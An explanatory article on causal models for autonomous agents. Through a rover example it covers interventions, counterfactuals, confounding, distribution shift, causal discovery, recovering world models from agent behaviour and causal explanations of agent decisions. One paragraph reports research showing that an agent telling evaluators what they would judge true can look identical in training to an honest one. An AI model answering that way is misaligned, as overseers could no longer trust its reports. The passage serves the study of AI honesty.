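# Causal explanations, causal constraints and causal monitoring for autonomous agents

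## What a causal model lets an agent compute

A causal model describes which features of a system directly affect which others, and by what rule. Researchers have long used such models in agriculture, econometrics and epidemiology, and computer scientists have recently connected them to machine learning. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot or a program that manages a shop's stock. Its designers can give it a causal model of its surroundings, or it can learn one from data.

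People who operate an autonomous agent want to know why it acted as it did, whether it will stay within its limits, and what has changed when its performance drops. Records of past behaviour are not enough to answer any of these questions. Explaining why a car braked, or whether the braking mattered, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is a counterfactual. Keeping an agent within limits requires predicting what an action would cause if the agent took it. This is a question about an intervention, a change imposed on a system from outside. A drop in performance also involves an intervention, but in this case the agent's surroundings have changed and the agent has to work out how.

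Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange such questions on a ladder with three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. "If I brake hard, will the car avoid an accident?" belongs to doing. "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" belongs to imagining, because the car did brake hard and the answer depends on what would have happened if it had not. In general, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to questions at a higher one.

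### A rover on wet and dry floors

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. For example, a rover might deliver parcels inside a large building. On each trip, the floor is wet or dry, the rover goes fast or slowly, and it slips or does not. The model has one equation for each of these three variables, and each equation has its own noise term U, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

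- Floor := wet if U_floor < 0.2, otherwise dry.
- Speed := fast if U_speed < 0.9 on a dry floor, or if U_speed < 0.1 on a wet one; otherwise slow.
- Slip := yes if U_slip < q, otherwise no. The threshold q is 0.5 for fast driving on a wet floor and 0.05 for fast driving on a dry one; for slow driving it is 0.1 on a wet floor and 0.01 on a dry one.

So one floor in five is wet, and the rover slips half the time when it drives fast on a wet floor. The middle equation describes how people drove the rover before it became autonomous. They drove fast on 90% of trips over dry floors and 10% of trips over wet ones.

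The sign ":=" gives an equation a direction, from cause to effect. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), such an equation cannot be rearranged to solve for the cause, as it could be in ordinary algebra. For example, wetting the floor makes the rover more likely to slip, but making the rover slip does not wet the floor.

The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from floor to speed, from floor to slip and from speed to slip. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an arrow only allows that one variable may affect another directly, while a missing arrow rules this out. Engineers may draw a graph from what they know of the machine or infer parts of it from data, but the rover's graph is given.

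A mechanism is the equation or conditional distribution that produces one variable from its direct causes. The equation contains more information. For example, "Fast driving on a wet floor slips with probability 0.5" is a conditional distribution. The slip equation above implies it, and also implies that the same noise term decides the outcome at both speeds. Conditional distributions are enough to predict the effects of actions, but computing counterfactuals requires the equations.

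### Doing is different from seeing

In the notation that Pearl introduced, do(speed = fast) stands for an intervention that sets the speed to fast whatever the floor is like. To compute its effect, one deletes the equation for speed, puts the constant "fast" in its place and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, the arrow from floor to speed disappears. What remains is an average over floors in their natural proportions:

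P(slip | do(fast)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

P(slip | do(slow)) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028

Fast driving therefore causes five times as many slips as slow driving. Suppose an analyst has only the drivers' logs and compares the slip rates of fast and slow trips. Fast trips on dry floors made up 72% of all trips and fast trips on wet floors 2%, so the logged slip rate for fast trips is (0.72 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5) / 0.74, or 6.2%. Slow trips were mostly on wet floors (18% of all trips, against 8% on dry floors), so their logged rate is (0.18 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.01) / 0.26, or 7.2%.

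| Speed | Slips on wet floors | Slips on dry floors | Share of logged trips at this speed that were on wet floors | Logged slip rate | Slip rate under do(speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 5% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Slow | 10% | 1% | 69.2% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

Fast driving looks slightly safer than slow driving in the pooled logs because the drivers slowed down where slips were likely. It is actually five times as dangerous on either kind of floor. An agent that learned its speed from the pooled logs would learn to drive fast everywhere.

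Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* covers its analysis with causal graphs. The floor is a confounder, a common cause of an action and its outcome, which makes logged success rates misleading about the action's effect. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the logged average and the true effect as averages over the confounder's values with different weights. The logged average weights each value by how often it occurs among cases where someone took that action, and the true effect weights it by how often it occurs across all cases. For fast driving, the wet floor has a weight of 0.027 in the logged average and 0.2 in the true effect.

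The gap can be much wider than in the rover example. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians choose between two treatments and give the better one only to the oldest fifth of their patients, who do not recover under either. If the better treatment would cure 40% of all patients and the worse one 30%, the recovery rates in the clinic's records are 0% for the better treatment and 37.5% for the worse. These rates rank the treatments in the wrong order, and a larger sample would only increase statistical confidence in that ranking.

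An effect is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data and the assumed causal graph. If the rover's logs record the floor, the effect of speed is identifiable. The agent can estimate the slip rate for each speed on each floor, then average each speed's rates across floors with the weights 0.2 and 0.8, as in the two formulas above. This is called the back-door adjustment because it blocks the path from action to outcome that runs backwards through their common cause.

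Suppose instead that nobody recorded the floor. A model that leaves out the floor, and in which the rover slips on 6.2% of fast trips and 7.2% of slow ones, would then fit the logs perfectly, as the true model does. The two models predict different slip rates under do(fast), but more logging could not distinguish them. An experiment in which the operator set the speed by tossing a coin on each trip could, because the floor would no longer influence the speed, and the slip rates would settle at 14% for fast trips and 2.8% for slow ones.

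### What would have happened

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case, given what was observed, if something had been different. Suppose the rover drove fast on a wet floor and slipped, and its operator wants to know whether driving slowly would have prevented the slip. Computing the answer takes three steps, which textbooks call abduction, action and prediction.

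1. *Infer the noise.* A fast trip on a wet floor ends in a slip only when U_slip is below 0.5. The rover slipped, so on this trip U_slip lay somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with all values in that range equally likely.
2. *Change the action.* Replace the equation for speed with the constant "slow", and keep the floor wet.
3. *Recompute.* A slow trip on a wet floor ends in a slip only when U_slip is below 0.1. Given the range from the first step, the probability of that is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

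Driving slowly would therefore have prevented the slip with probability 0.8. Before a trip, one would forecast that a slow rover on a wet floor stays upright with probability 0.9. The probability is lower after a slip because the slip is evidence of unlucky conditions, perhaps an especially slick patch, and some conditions are bad enough that a slow rover would slip too.

In an example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, Y := 3X + U, where U is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Observing X = 2 and Y = 6.5 determines that U was 0.5, so Y would have been exactly 3.5 had X been 1. If X is set to 1 in a new case, U is unknown, so the model gives only a distribution for Y, with mean 3 and variance 1.

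The steps also connect the levels of Pearl's ladder, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains. Without the second step, the procedure yields ordinary prediction from observations, and without the first, it yields the effect of an intervention.

The 0.8 cannot be checked directly, because each trip has one speed and its outcome at the other speed is never observed. For this reason the effect of speed on a single trip is not identifiable without further assumptions, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that some scholars regard counterfactual statements as unscientific. A partial check comes from Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), who prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that counterfactual answers, averaged over all the cases the model generates, equal the effect of the intervention. Replaying every logged rover trip at slow speed illustrates this. The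 trips that were already slow contribute the slips they had, 1.88% of all trips. The fast trips that ended in a slip, 4.6% of the total, each slip again with probability 0.2 and add 0.92%. Fast trips without a slip add nothing, because a slow rover would not slip in any draw where a fast one did not. The sum is 2.8%, the same as P(slip | do(slow)), which an experiment could confirm.

That agreement supports the average but doesn't settle what would have happened on a single trip. The 0.8 depends on the assumption that one noise term determines slips at both speeds, which no data on trips can test. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the same point more generally, saying that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the noise enters the equations.

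### Many decisions in a row

A single trip involves one choice, but most agents make a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, such as "fast on dry floors, slow on wet ones."

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state and a reward for each step. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For the rover, the state might consist of its position, the condition of the floor ahead and the parcels still on board. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot fully observe the state. The rover faces a POMDP if it can judge the floor only from a blurry camera image, and a good policy will then use earlier images as well as the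 latest one.

An MDP becomes a causal graph when one unrolls it over time, that is, gives every variable a separate copy for each step. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write the equations for step t as follows:

- A_t = π(S_t): the policy π picks the action from the state.
- R_t = f_R(S_t, A_t): state and action fix the reward.
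- S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t): state, action and a fresh noise term fix the next state.

Arrows run from each state to the action, and from the state and action to both the reward and the next state. Because no arrow points backwards in time, the graph has no loops, even if the rover returns to the same corridor many times. The graph for a POMDP also has an observation at each step, with an arrow to it from the state, and the action depends on the history of observations instead of the state. Buesing and colleagues show that for any POMDP there is a structural causal model that generates the same sequences of states, observations and actions.

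Under this translation, switching to a different policy is an intervention, because the switch replaces the equation for the action at every step and leaves the equations for the world unchanged. The translation also lets an agent answer counterfactual questions about a whole episode. The agent infers the noise term for each observed step from the transition that occurred, then runs the equations forward again with another action. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) is an early paper that uses this construction to work out what different actions would have led to.

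Modelling a problem as an MDP does not, however, rule out confounding. The three equations above contain no hidden common cause, because the policy depends only on the state, but human drivers or managers often act on things that no sensor records. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop in which an unrecorded operating error affects both the manager's orders and the day's profit. On days when the shelf was empty and the manager ordered nothing, the recorded profit averaged 0.1. An agent that ordered nothing whenever the shelf was empty would average 0.82. The probabilities and rewards from the books and those from the intervention both satisfy the definition of an MDP, so a planning algorithm could run on either. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment with this confounded structure, there is another with identical passive records in which the actions have different effects.

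An agent's own logs are a more reliable source for estimating the effects of actions than a predecessor's. If the rover chooses its speed from the recorded state alone, perhaps with some independent randomness, no hidden factor can influence both its speed and its slips, so the logged slip rates within each state measure the true effects of speed.

### When the world changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was built for and those it encounters. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) also motivate the problem with a delivery rover. Their rover learns to drive in towns with temperate weather and then moves somewhere with different friction, visibility and wear. They represent the shift as an intervention on one or more mechanisms. Such an intervention can replace one conditional distribution with another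 instead of fixing a variable at a value, as do(speed = fast) does.

Their basic tool is a table of probabilities that remaps the values of a variable after its old mechanism has produced them. Suppose the building's roof begins to leak, so that a quarter of the floors that would have been dry are now wet, while wet floors stay wet. The probability of a wet floor rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Putting this value into the old formula raises the slip rate under do(fast) from 14% to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. The agent doesn't have to relearn the slip mechanism, because the leak did not change it.

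This efficiency depends on mechanisms being separable. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the principle that changing one mechanism does not change the others. It also hypothesizes that small shifts usually alter only a few mechanisms at once. This hypothesis is plausible for a leaking roof, but less so for a move to another country, where floors, tyres and loads may all differ.

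An agent that monitors only the overall slip rate can mistake a change in one mechanism for a change in another. If the roof did not leak but worn tyres raised the slip rate for fast driving on wet floors from 50% to 95%, the overall rate would also be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%. The agent can tell the two cases apart by tracking the rate on each kind of floor. The leak doubles the share of wet floors but leaves the rates at 50% on wet floors and 5% on dry ones, while worn tyres raise the rate on wet floors and leave their share at 0.2.

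The slip rate in the logs of human drivers can also rise because the drivers change how they choose their speed. If they stopped looking at the floor and chose their speed by habit, the logged slip rate for fast trips would climb from 6.2% to 14%, even though the roof, the tyres and the true effect of speed had not changed. An operator who responded by replacing the tyres would not be fixing the cause of the increase.

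## Where the causal model comes from and how far it can be trusted

The rover's operator can tell a leaking roof from worn tyres only if the causal graph is right. The graph can come from people who know the system, from passively collected data, from the agent's own experiments or from the behaviour of an agent that already performs well.

### Expert knowledge

Engineers who draw a graph by hand supply the arrows and sometimes equations from physics, but the probabilities usually have to come from data. The order of events rules out many graphs. For example, a floor is wet or dry before anyone chooses a speed, and they choose it before any slip, so no arrow can run from slip to speed or from speed to floor.

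Timing does not show which of the remaining arrows exist, or whether an overlooked factor affects both speed and slips. An expert may also draw one graph when different conditions need different graphs. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. A graph that leaves out the lock will be wrong whenever the door is locked.

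### Causal discovery from passive data

Causal discovery means inferring the graph from data, usually a table with a column for each variable and a row for each case. A classic method is the PC algorithm of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent, either overall or among cases that agree on certain other variables. It then looks for two unlinked variables that are both linked to a third. If holding the third fixed makes the two related, both arrows must point into the third.

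This would work if a coin toss had decided the rover's speed on each trip. Floor and speed would then be unrelated across all trips. But among trips without a slip, 11.6% of the fast ones and 18.5% of the slow ones would be on wet floors, because a fast rover that didn't slip was probably on a dry floor. The algorithm would correctly draw arrows from floor and speed to slip.

The human drivers' logs contain no such pattern. Every pair of variables is related, whether or not the third is held fixed, so the algorithm removes no links and cannot direct any. Six loop-free graphs link all three variables, and all six fit the logs perfectly. They give three different slip rates under do(fast): 14% for the true graph, 6.2% for the two in which speed comes first, and 6.5%, the overall slip rate, for the three in which slipping affects speed. Data from more trips would not rule out any of the six,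 but the facts about timing rule out all except the true graph.

The algorithm also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only because arrows are missing, never because effects cancel out. If drivers slowed down on wet floors by exactly enough to keep the slip rate constant, this assumption would fail and the algorithm would miss the floor's effect on slips.

Hidden confounders are also a problem because PC assumes that the table includes every common cause. A related algorithm, FCI, does not make this assumption, but some links in its output may stand for an arrow in either direction or for a hidden common cause. If the logs had no column for the floor, neither algorithm could recover the effect of speed on slips.

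Missing values can create false links. Suppose that a coin toss sets the speed and that every slip knocks out the floor sensor. An analyst who dropped the incomplete rows would be left with only the trips without a slip, and would find a link between floor and speed that does not exist. A model can include the cause of the gaps as another variable, but an analyst generally cannot tell from the recorded values alone why the others are missing.

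These methods also require someone to choose the variables first. A rover's camera records pixels, but no single pixel makes the rover slip. Researchers in causal representation learning try to learn variables such as "wet floor", and the causal arrows between them, from raw data. Many sets of variables can reproduce the same images equally well, so choosing among them requires labels, interventions or further assumptions.

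### Experiments by the agent

Intervening on a variable removes the arrows into it, which helps show the direction of each link. Zhao and colleagues prove that a set of experiments identifies the graph if, for every arrow, some experiment sets exactly one of the two variables it connects. Experiments on speed and on the floor would satisfy this condition for the rover.

The speed experiment alone is enough to settle the direction of all three arrows if there are no hidden common causes. When a coin toss sets the speed, the link between floor and speed disappears, so that arrow must run from floor to speed. Slips still depend on speed, so there is an arrow from speed to slip. An arrow from slip to floor would complete a loop, so the last arrow must run from floor to slip.

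Zhao and colleagues built an agent that estimates a probability for each possible arrow in the causal graph and earns a reward for exploring states where these probabilities are most uncertain. To check its estimates, the agent then sets a variable to a new value and updates the probabilities according to how the other variables respond. Zhao and colleagues measured how accurately the learned model predicted unfamiliar states in a simulated environment called Chemical. With a fork-shaped graph and noise in two variables, accuracy was 63% (standard deviation 14 points) with these interventional checks and 48% (standard deviation 8 points) without them. With a chain-shaped graph, the checks made almost no difference to accuracy, with changes between a loss of 0.8 points and a gain of 1.6.

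An agent can experiment only on what it can reach, and some experiments require actions with bad results. To learn how dangerous speed is on wet floors, the rover has to drive fast on them and slip half the time. *Graph Learning is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) proves that learning the graph and earning rewards can conflict completely, because in some problems none of the high-reward actions helps to identify the direct causes of the reward.

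### Reading the model from an agent's behaviour

An agent that performs well however its surroundings change seems to need some understanding of causes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved theorems that formalize this intuition. They use a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with a decision, a utility that scores the outcome, and chance variables for everything else. The agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

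The theorems cover shifts caused by local interventions, each of which remaps a variable's values by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as "every dry floor becomes wet". A mixture applies several such rules with given probabilities. The leaking roof that wets a quarter of the dry floors is an example. The two main assumptions are that the decision does not influence any chance variable that affects the utility, and that the best policy depends on the environment's distribution.

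- **Theorem 1.** For almost all such diagrams, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable upstream of the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** Policies with regret of at most δ under all these mixtures determine an approximate model. Each conditional probability in it is off by at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly for small δ. The recovered graph may lack weak arrows but has no false ones.
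- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, a model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε, for any utility that depends on the decision and the model's variables.

"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another variable and leaves the expected utility the same.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best action switches. Suppose the rover must choose its speed before it sees the floor. A fast trip is worth 1 unit more than a slow one, and a slip costs 10 units. Fast driving raises the chance of a slip by 0.04 on a dry floor and by 0.4 on a wet one, so on average it gains 0.6 units on dry floors and loses 3 on wet ones. If the payoff includes the expected cost of slips, the decision affects only the utility, as the theorems require. An outsider who knows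 these payoffs can work out how often floors are wet by watching the agent:

1. Under normal conditions, the agent drives slowly.
2. If someone dries every floor, it drives fast.
3. The outsider mixes the two, with normal conditions having probability q and dried floors 1 − q. As q rises from 0, the agent switches from fast to slow at q = 5/6.
4. The two speeds are equally good at the switch. With these payoffs, that happens when one floor in six is wet, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 3 × 1/6. The share of wet floors in the mixture is q × P(wet), so P(wet) = (1/6) / (5/6) = 0.2.

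The outsider finds arrows by repeating the procedure with other variables fixed. If the model also included rain, the outsider would estimate P(wet) once with rain and once without. If the two estimates differed, that would mean rain affects whether the floor is wet. The full proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards through their causes.

Regret makes the switching point less exact. If the rover's regret can be as high as 0.06 units, the rover may switch anywhere between q = 0.75 and q = 0.92, and the outsider's estimate of P(wet) may be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.22.

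Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose the better action unless the worse one stayed within the regret bound, in which case it chose at random. Even with a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the method correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The method was given the utility function and the list of variables, which an outsider studying a real agent might not have.

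### Agents that change their surroundings

The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment allows classification and forecasting but excludes most of robotics, and Markov decision processes in general. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction by proving that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the environment.

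Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out the extraction algorithm. In its worked example, an agent earns 1 for matching a hidden variable A and 0 otherwise. When another variable, B, is held at 0, the agent's choice switches at q = 5/7, which implies that A is 0 with probability 0.7. When B is held at 1, that probability is 0.1, so B is a cause of A.

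The user of the algorithm must already know which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. If slips were a separate variable in the rover's model, for example, the user would have to supply the effect of speed on slips. The agent must also be optimal under every mixture of shifts, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ceriscioli suggests in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (2026) that when an agent is suboptimal, it may be more useful to recover its beliefs about its environment, which may be wrong.

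Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to shifts with the ability to reach many goals. They consider a fully observed environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

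√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its first action which one is more likely to succeed. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by up to about 0.1. For a probability of 0.01, the rover's slip rate when driving slowly on a dry floor, the estimate can be off by up to 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at reaching goals and still be badly wrong about how likely rare accidents are.

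Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. Their world model is narrower than a causal graph because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions but does not separate the mechanisms that a leaking roof or worn tyres would change.

### Do present-day agents have causal models?

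The Richens–Everitt result applies only to agents with low regret under every mixture of local shifts to every relevant variable, including variables the agent cannot observe. Benchmarks test only a tiny fraction of these shifts, so success on them does not show that today's capable agents contain causal models. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have less complete causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. For example, if a rover adapted to any change in how often floors are wet, we could infer that frequency from its behavior, but we might learn nothing about whether rain or cleaning was responsible.

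The word "contain" also overstates what the theorems establish about an agent's internals. They show only that one could compute a causal model from the agent's policies under all the shifts. A lookup table with the best action for each shift would satisfy the same conditions. An agent that retrained after every shift could satisfy them too, but it might get the causal information from the new data and be unable to predict a shift's effects beforehand. For this reason, Richens and Everitt focus on agents that know which shift has occurred and adapt without retraining. Unknown shifts are harder, and Ceriscioli and Mohan handle them by planning with a causal POMDP.

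Looking inside a network provides more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence of a world model in one small domain, but it does not show that agents in messier settings have one.

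Asking the agent is not a reliable substitute. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. An honest agent and one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge true can behave identically throughout training. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. Such training might still produce an honest agent, but its behaviour in training would not confirm that it was honest.

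### Does a causal model help a language-model agent?

Designers can supply a causal model to an agent that has not learned one. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) tests whether this helps. Its system, Causal Compose, records how each part of a software environment responds to actions on other parts, and keeps a causal arrow between two parts when the response has a consistent direction and delay. Before the language model acts, the system checks the action's prerequisites and predicts its effects. If there is a conflict, the system has the model revise the action. After the action, it compares the prediction with the result.

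The tests included ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for a shop or an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of event sequences, without causal structure | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
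| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Causal Compose did best in all three, but these numbers are weak evidence that the graph itself was responsible. On ALFWorld, an agent given the true graph solved only one more of the 134 tasks than an agent with no world model. In a separate comparison on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the same true graph. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the checks, the feedback and the way the prompt presents the information.

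The samples are also small. Assuming the ALFWorld runs are independent, the 12-point lead over the sequence model is about twice its standard error, and the 8-point lead over no world model is only 1.3 times its standard error. Many of the τ-bench figures are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 tasks per condition, so one task changes a score by nearly 5 points. Song and Cai caution against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings. The retail runs cost only about one cent each and the ALFWorld runs about 2.5 cents, which suggests inexpensive models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

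The support for causal structure is clearer in their simulations, where they could control the confounding. As they strengthened a hidden confounder, the sequence model's squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at 0.040. They also prove that more data of the same kind cannot remove the sequence model's error.

For an agent that has to discover the causal graph, Song and Cai bound the probability of missing at least one true arrow by |E| × exp(−Nqr), where |E| is the number of true arrows, N the number of checks per arrow, q the chance that the relevant action occurs in a check, and r the chance of detecting the response. With ten arrows, 20 checks each and q = r = 0.5, the bound is about 7%. There is no matching bound on false arrows. The rule in the proof keeps an arrow after a single successful check, so more checks also create more opportunities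 for a coincidence to add a false one.

### Checking a graph

Each missing arrow in a graph implies that certain variables are independent, at least once others are held fixed, and this can be tested against data. The rover's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independences, and no pattern in the logs could show it to be wrong. Suppose the operator adds parcel damage to the model, with an arrow only from slip. Among trips with a slip, damage should then be equally common at both speeds. If slips damaged 30% of parcels at the fast speed and 10% at the slow speed, the graph would need an arrow from speed to damage.

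Passing such a test supports the graph only modestly, because other graphs may imply the same independences and a violation may go undetected in a small sample. For example, a thousand logged trips would include about 46 fast slips and 19 slow ones, so a gap between 30% and 10% would be only about twice its standard error.

A stronger check is to predict the result of an intervention that wasn't used to build the model. If the operator forced the rover to drive fast on 200 ordinary trips, the model that leaves out the floor would predict about 12 slips and the true model about 28, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A correct prediction would support the model's other predictions about speed, but not its predictions about a wetter building or its counterfactuals for single trips.

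When no experiment is possible, sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the graph would have to be to change the conclusion. One approach is to repeat the calculation with every graph that remains plausible. If the same action is best under all of them, the agent does not need to know which graph is correct.

Another is to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. In the pooled logs, the slip rate for fast trips is 0.86 times the rate for slow ones. Suppose some unrecorded hazard multiplies the risk of slipping by k at either speed. To correct for it, one multiplies the logged ratio by

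(1 + (k − 1) × p_slow) / (1 + (k − 1) × p_fast),

where p_slow and p_fast are the shares of slow and fast trips with the hazard. A hazard that merely doubled the risk would cancel the apparent advantage of fast driving if it were present on 28% of slow trips and 10% of fast ones. The wet floor, with k = 10 and shares of 69.2% and 2.7%, turns the ratio of 0.86 into the true ratio of 5.

The finding that fast driving is five times as dangerous as slow driving on each kind of floor is much harder to overturn. A further hidden hazard could explain it away completely only if it were at least five times as common on fast trips as on slow ones and raised the risk of slipping at least fivefold.

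## Explaining a decision from an explicit causal model

Suppose the rover slows down on a wet floor and its operator asks why. One answer describes the environment, where driving fast on a wet floor raises the chance of a slip from 10% to 50%. Another describes the policy, which chose the slow speed because of something in the rover's input. The first answer can be true even if the policy doesn't respond to wetness. If cleaners always put out a yellow sign when they mop, the rover may have learned to slow down for yellow signs. It would then drive fast through an unmarked puddle, even though wet floors still cause slips.

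### Following the chain to the reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts with a structural causal model of the environment, called an action-influence model. Each arrow in the model is associated with an action, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The rover's slip equation, for example, would split into one for fast driving and one for slow driving. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the action-influence model as a collection of causal models, one per action.

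The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, with four actions and nine state variables. An explanation takes four steps:

1. A person draws the graph by hand.
2. While the agent trains, the system stores every step it takes. It fits a regression for each equation, using only the steps in which the agent took the matching action.
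3. To explain an action, the system follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that stand for reward.
4. It keeps the first and last links of this chain and drops the ones between, so that the answer stays short.

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why A and not B?" by giving only what differs between the two. The system computes the causal chain for A from the current state, uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which B would have been the better choice, and compares them. In one case, the agent built a supply depot when a viewer expected barracks. It had one depot, while the simulated conditions for building barracks included three and were otherwise the same. The explanation was therefore that the agent built the depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units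 and buildings.

This calculation does not use the agent's policy. It assumes that the agent seeks reward through the causal paths in the graph. To test the assumption, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action. They picked the variable whose predicted value differed most from its current one, then chose the action attached to that variable's equation. With linear regression, the action predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and between 68% and 84% of the time in four simpler tasks. Accuracy was only 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle. The results include no comparison with always predicting the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how much the causal graph contributed.

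The user study tested whether the explanations help people predict the agent's actions. The 120 participants, recruited online, formed four equal groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about them. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

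| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the causal chain predicted the agent's behavior better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). The gain over no explanation was 2.4 points, or about one more correct prediction in eight. People with no explanation scored little better than the 8 points they would have got by always answering "I don't know". Scores with the more detailed version did not differ significantly from those in any other condition. Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables, but the groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the agent. These results are reasonable evidence that the explanations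 were useful for one agent in one game, but weaker evidence that they accurately described the agent, because a viewer can predict a reward-seeking agent well from a good account of the game.

### When two causes are each enough

A chain of arrows shows how one thing can affect another. *Actual causation* concerns whether it did so on a particular occasion. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

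The "but for" test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the operator programs the rover to drive slowly if the floor is wet or the parcel is glass, and it carries glass over a wet floor. If the floor had been dry, it would still have driven slowly because of the glass. If the parcel had contained books, it would still have driven slowly because of the wet floor. By the test, then, neither the floor nor the glass caused it to slow down. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest fire when lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it.

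Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. In a given model and situation, X = x is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the event both happened.
2. For some set W of other variables and some different value x′, changing X to x′ while holding W fixed would have prevented the event.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

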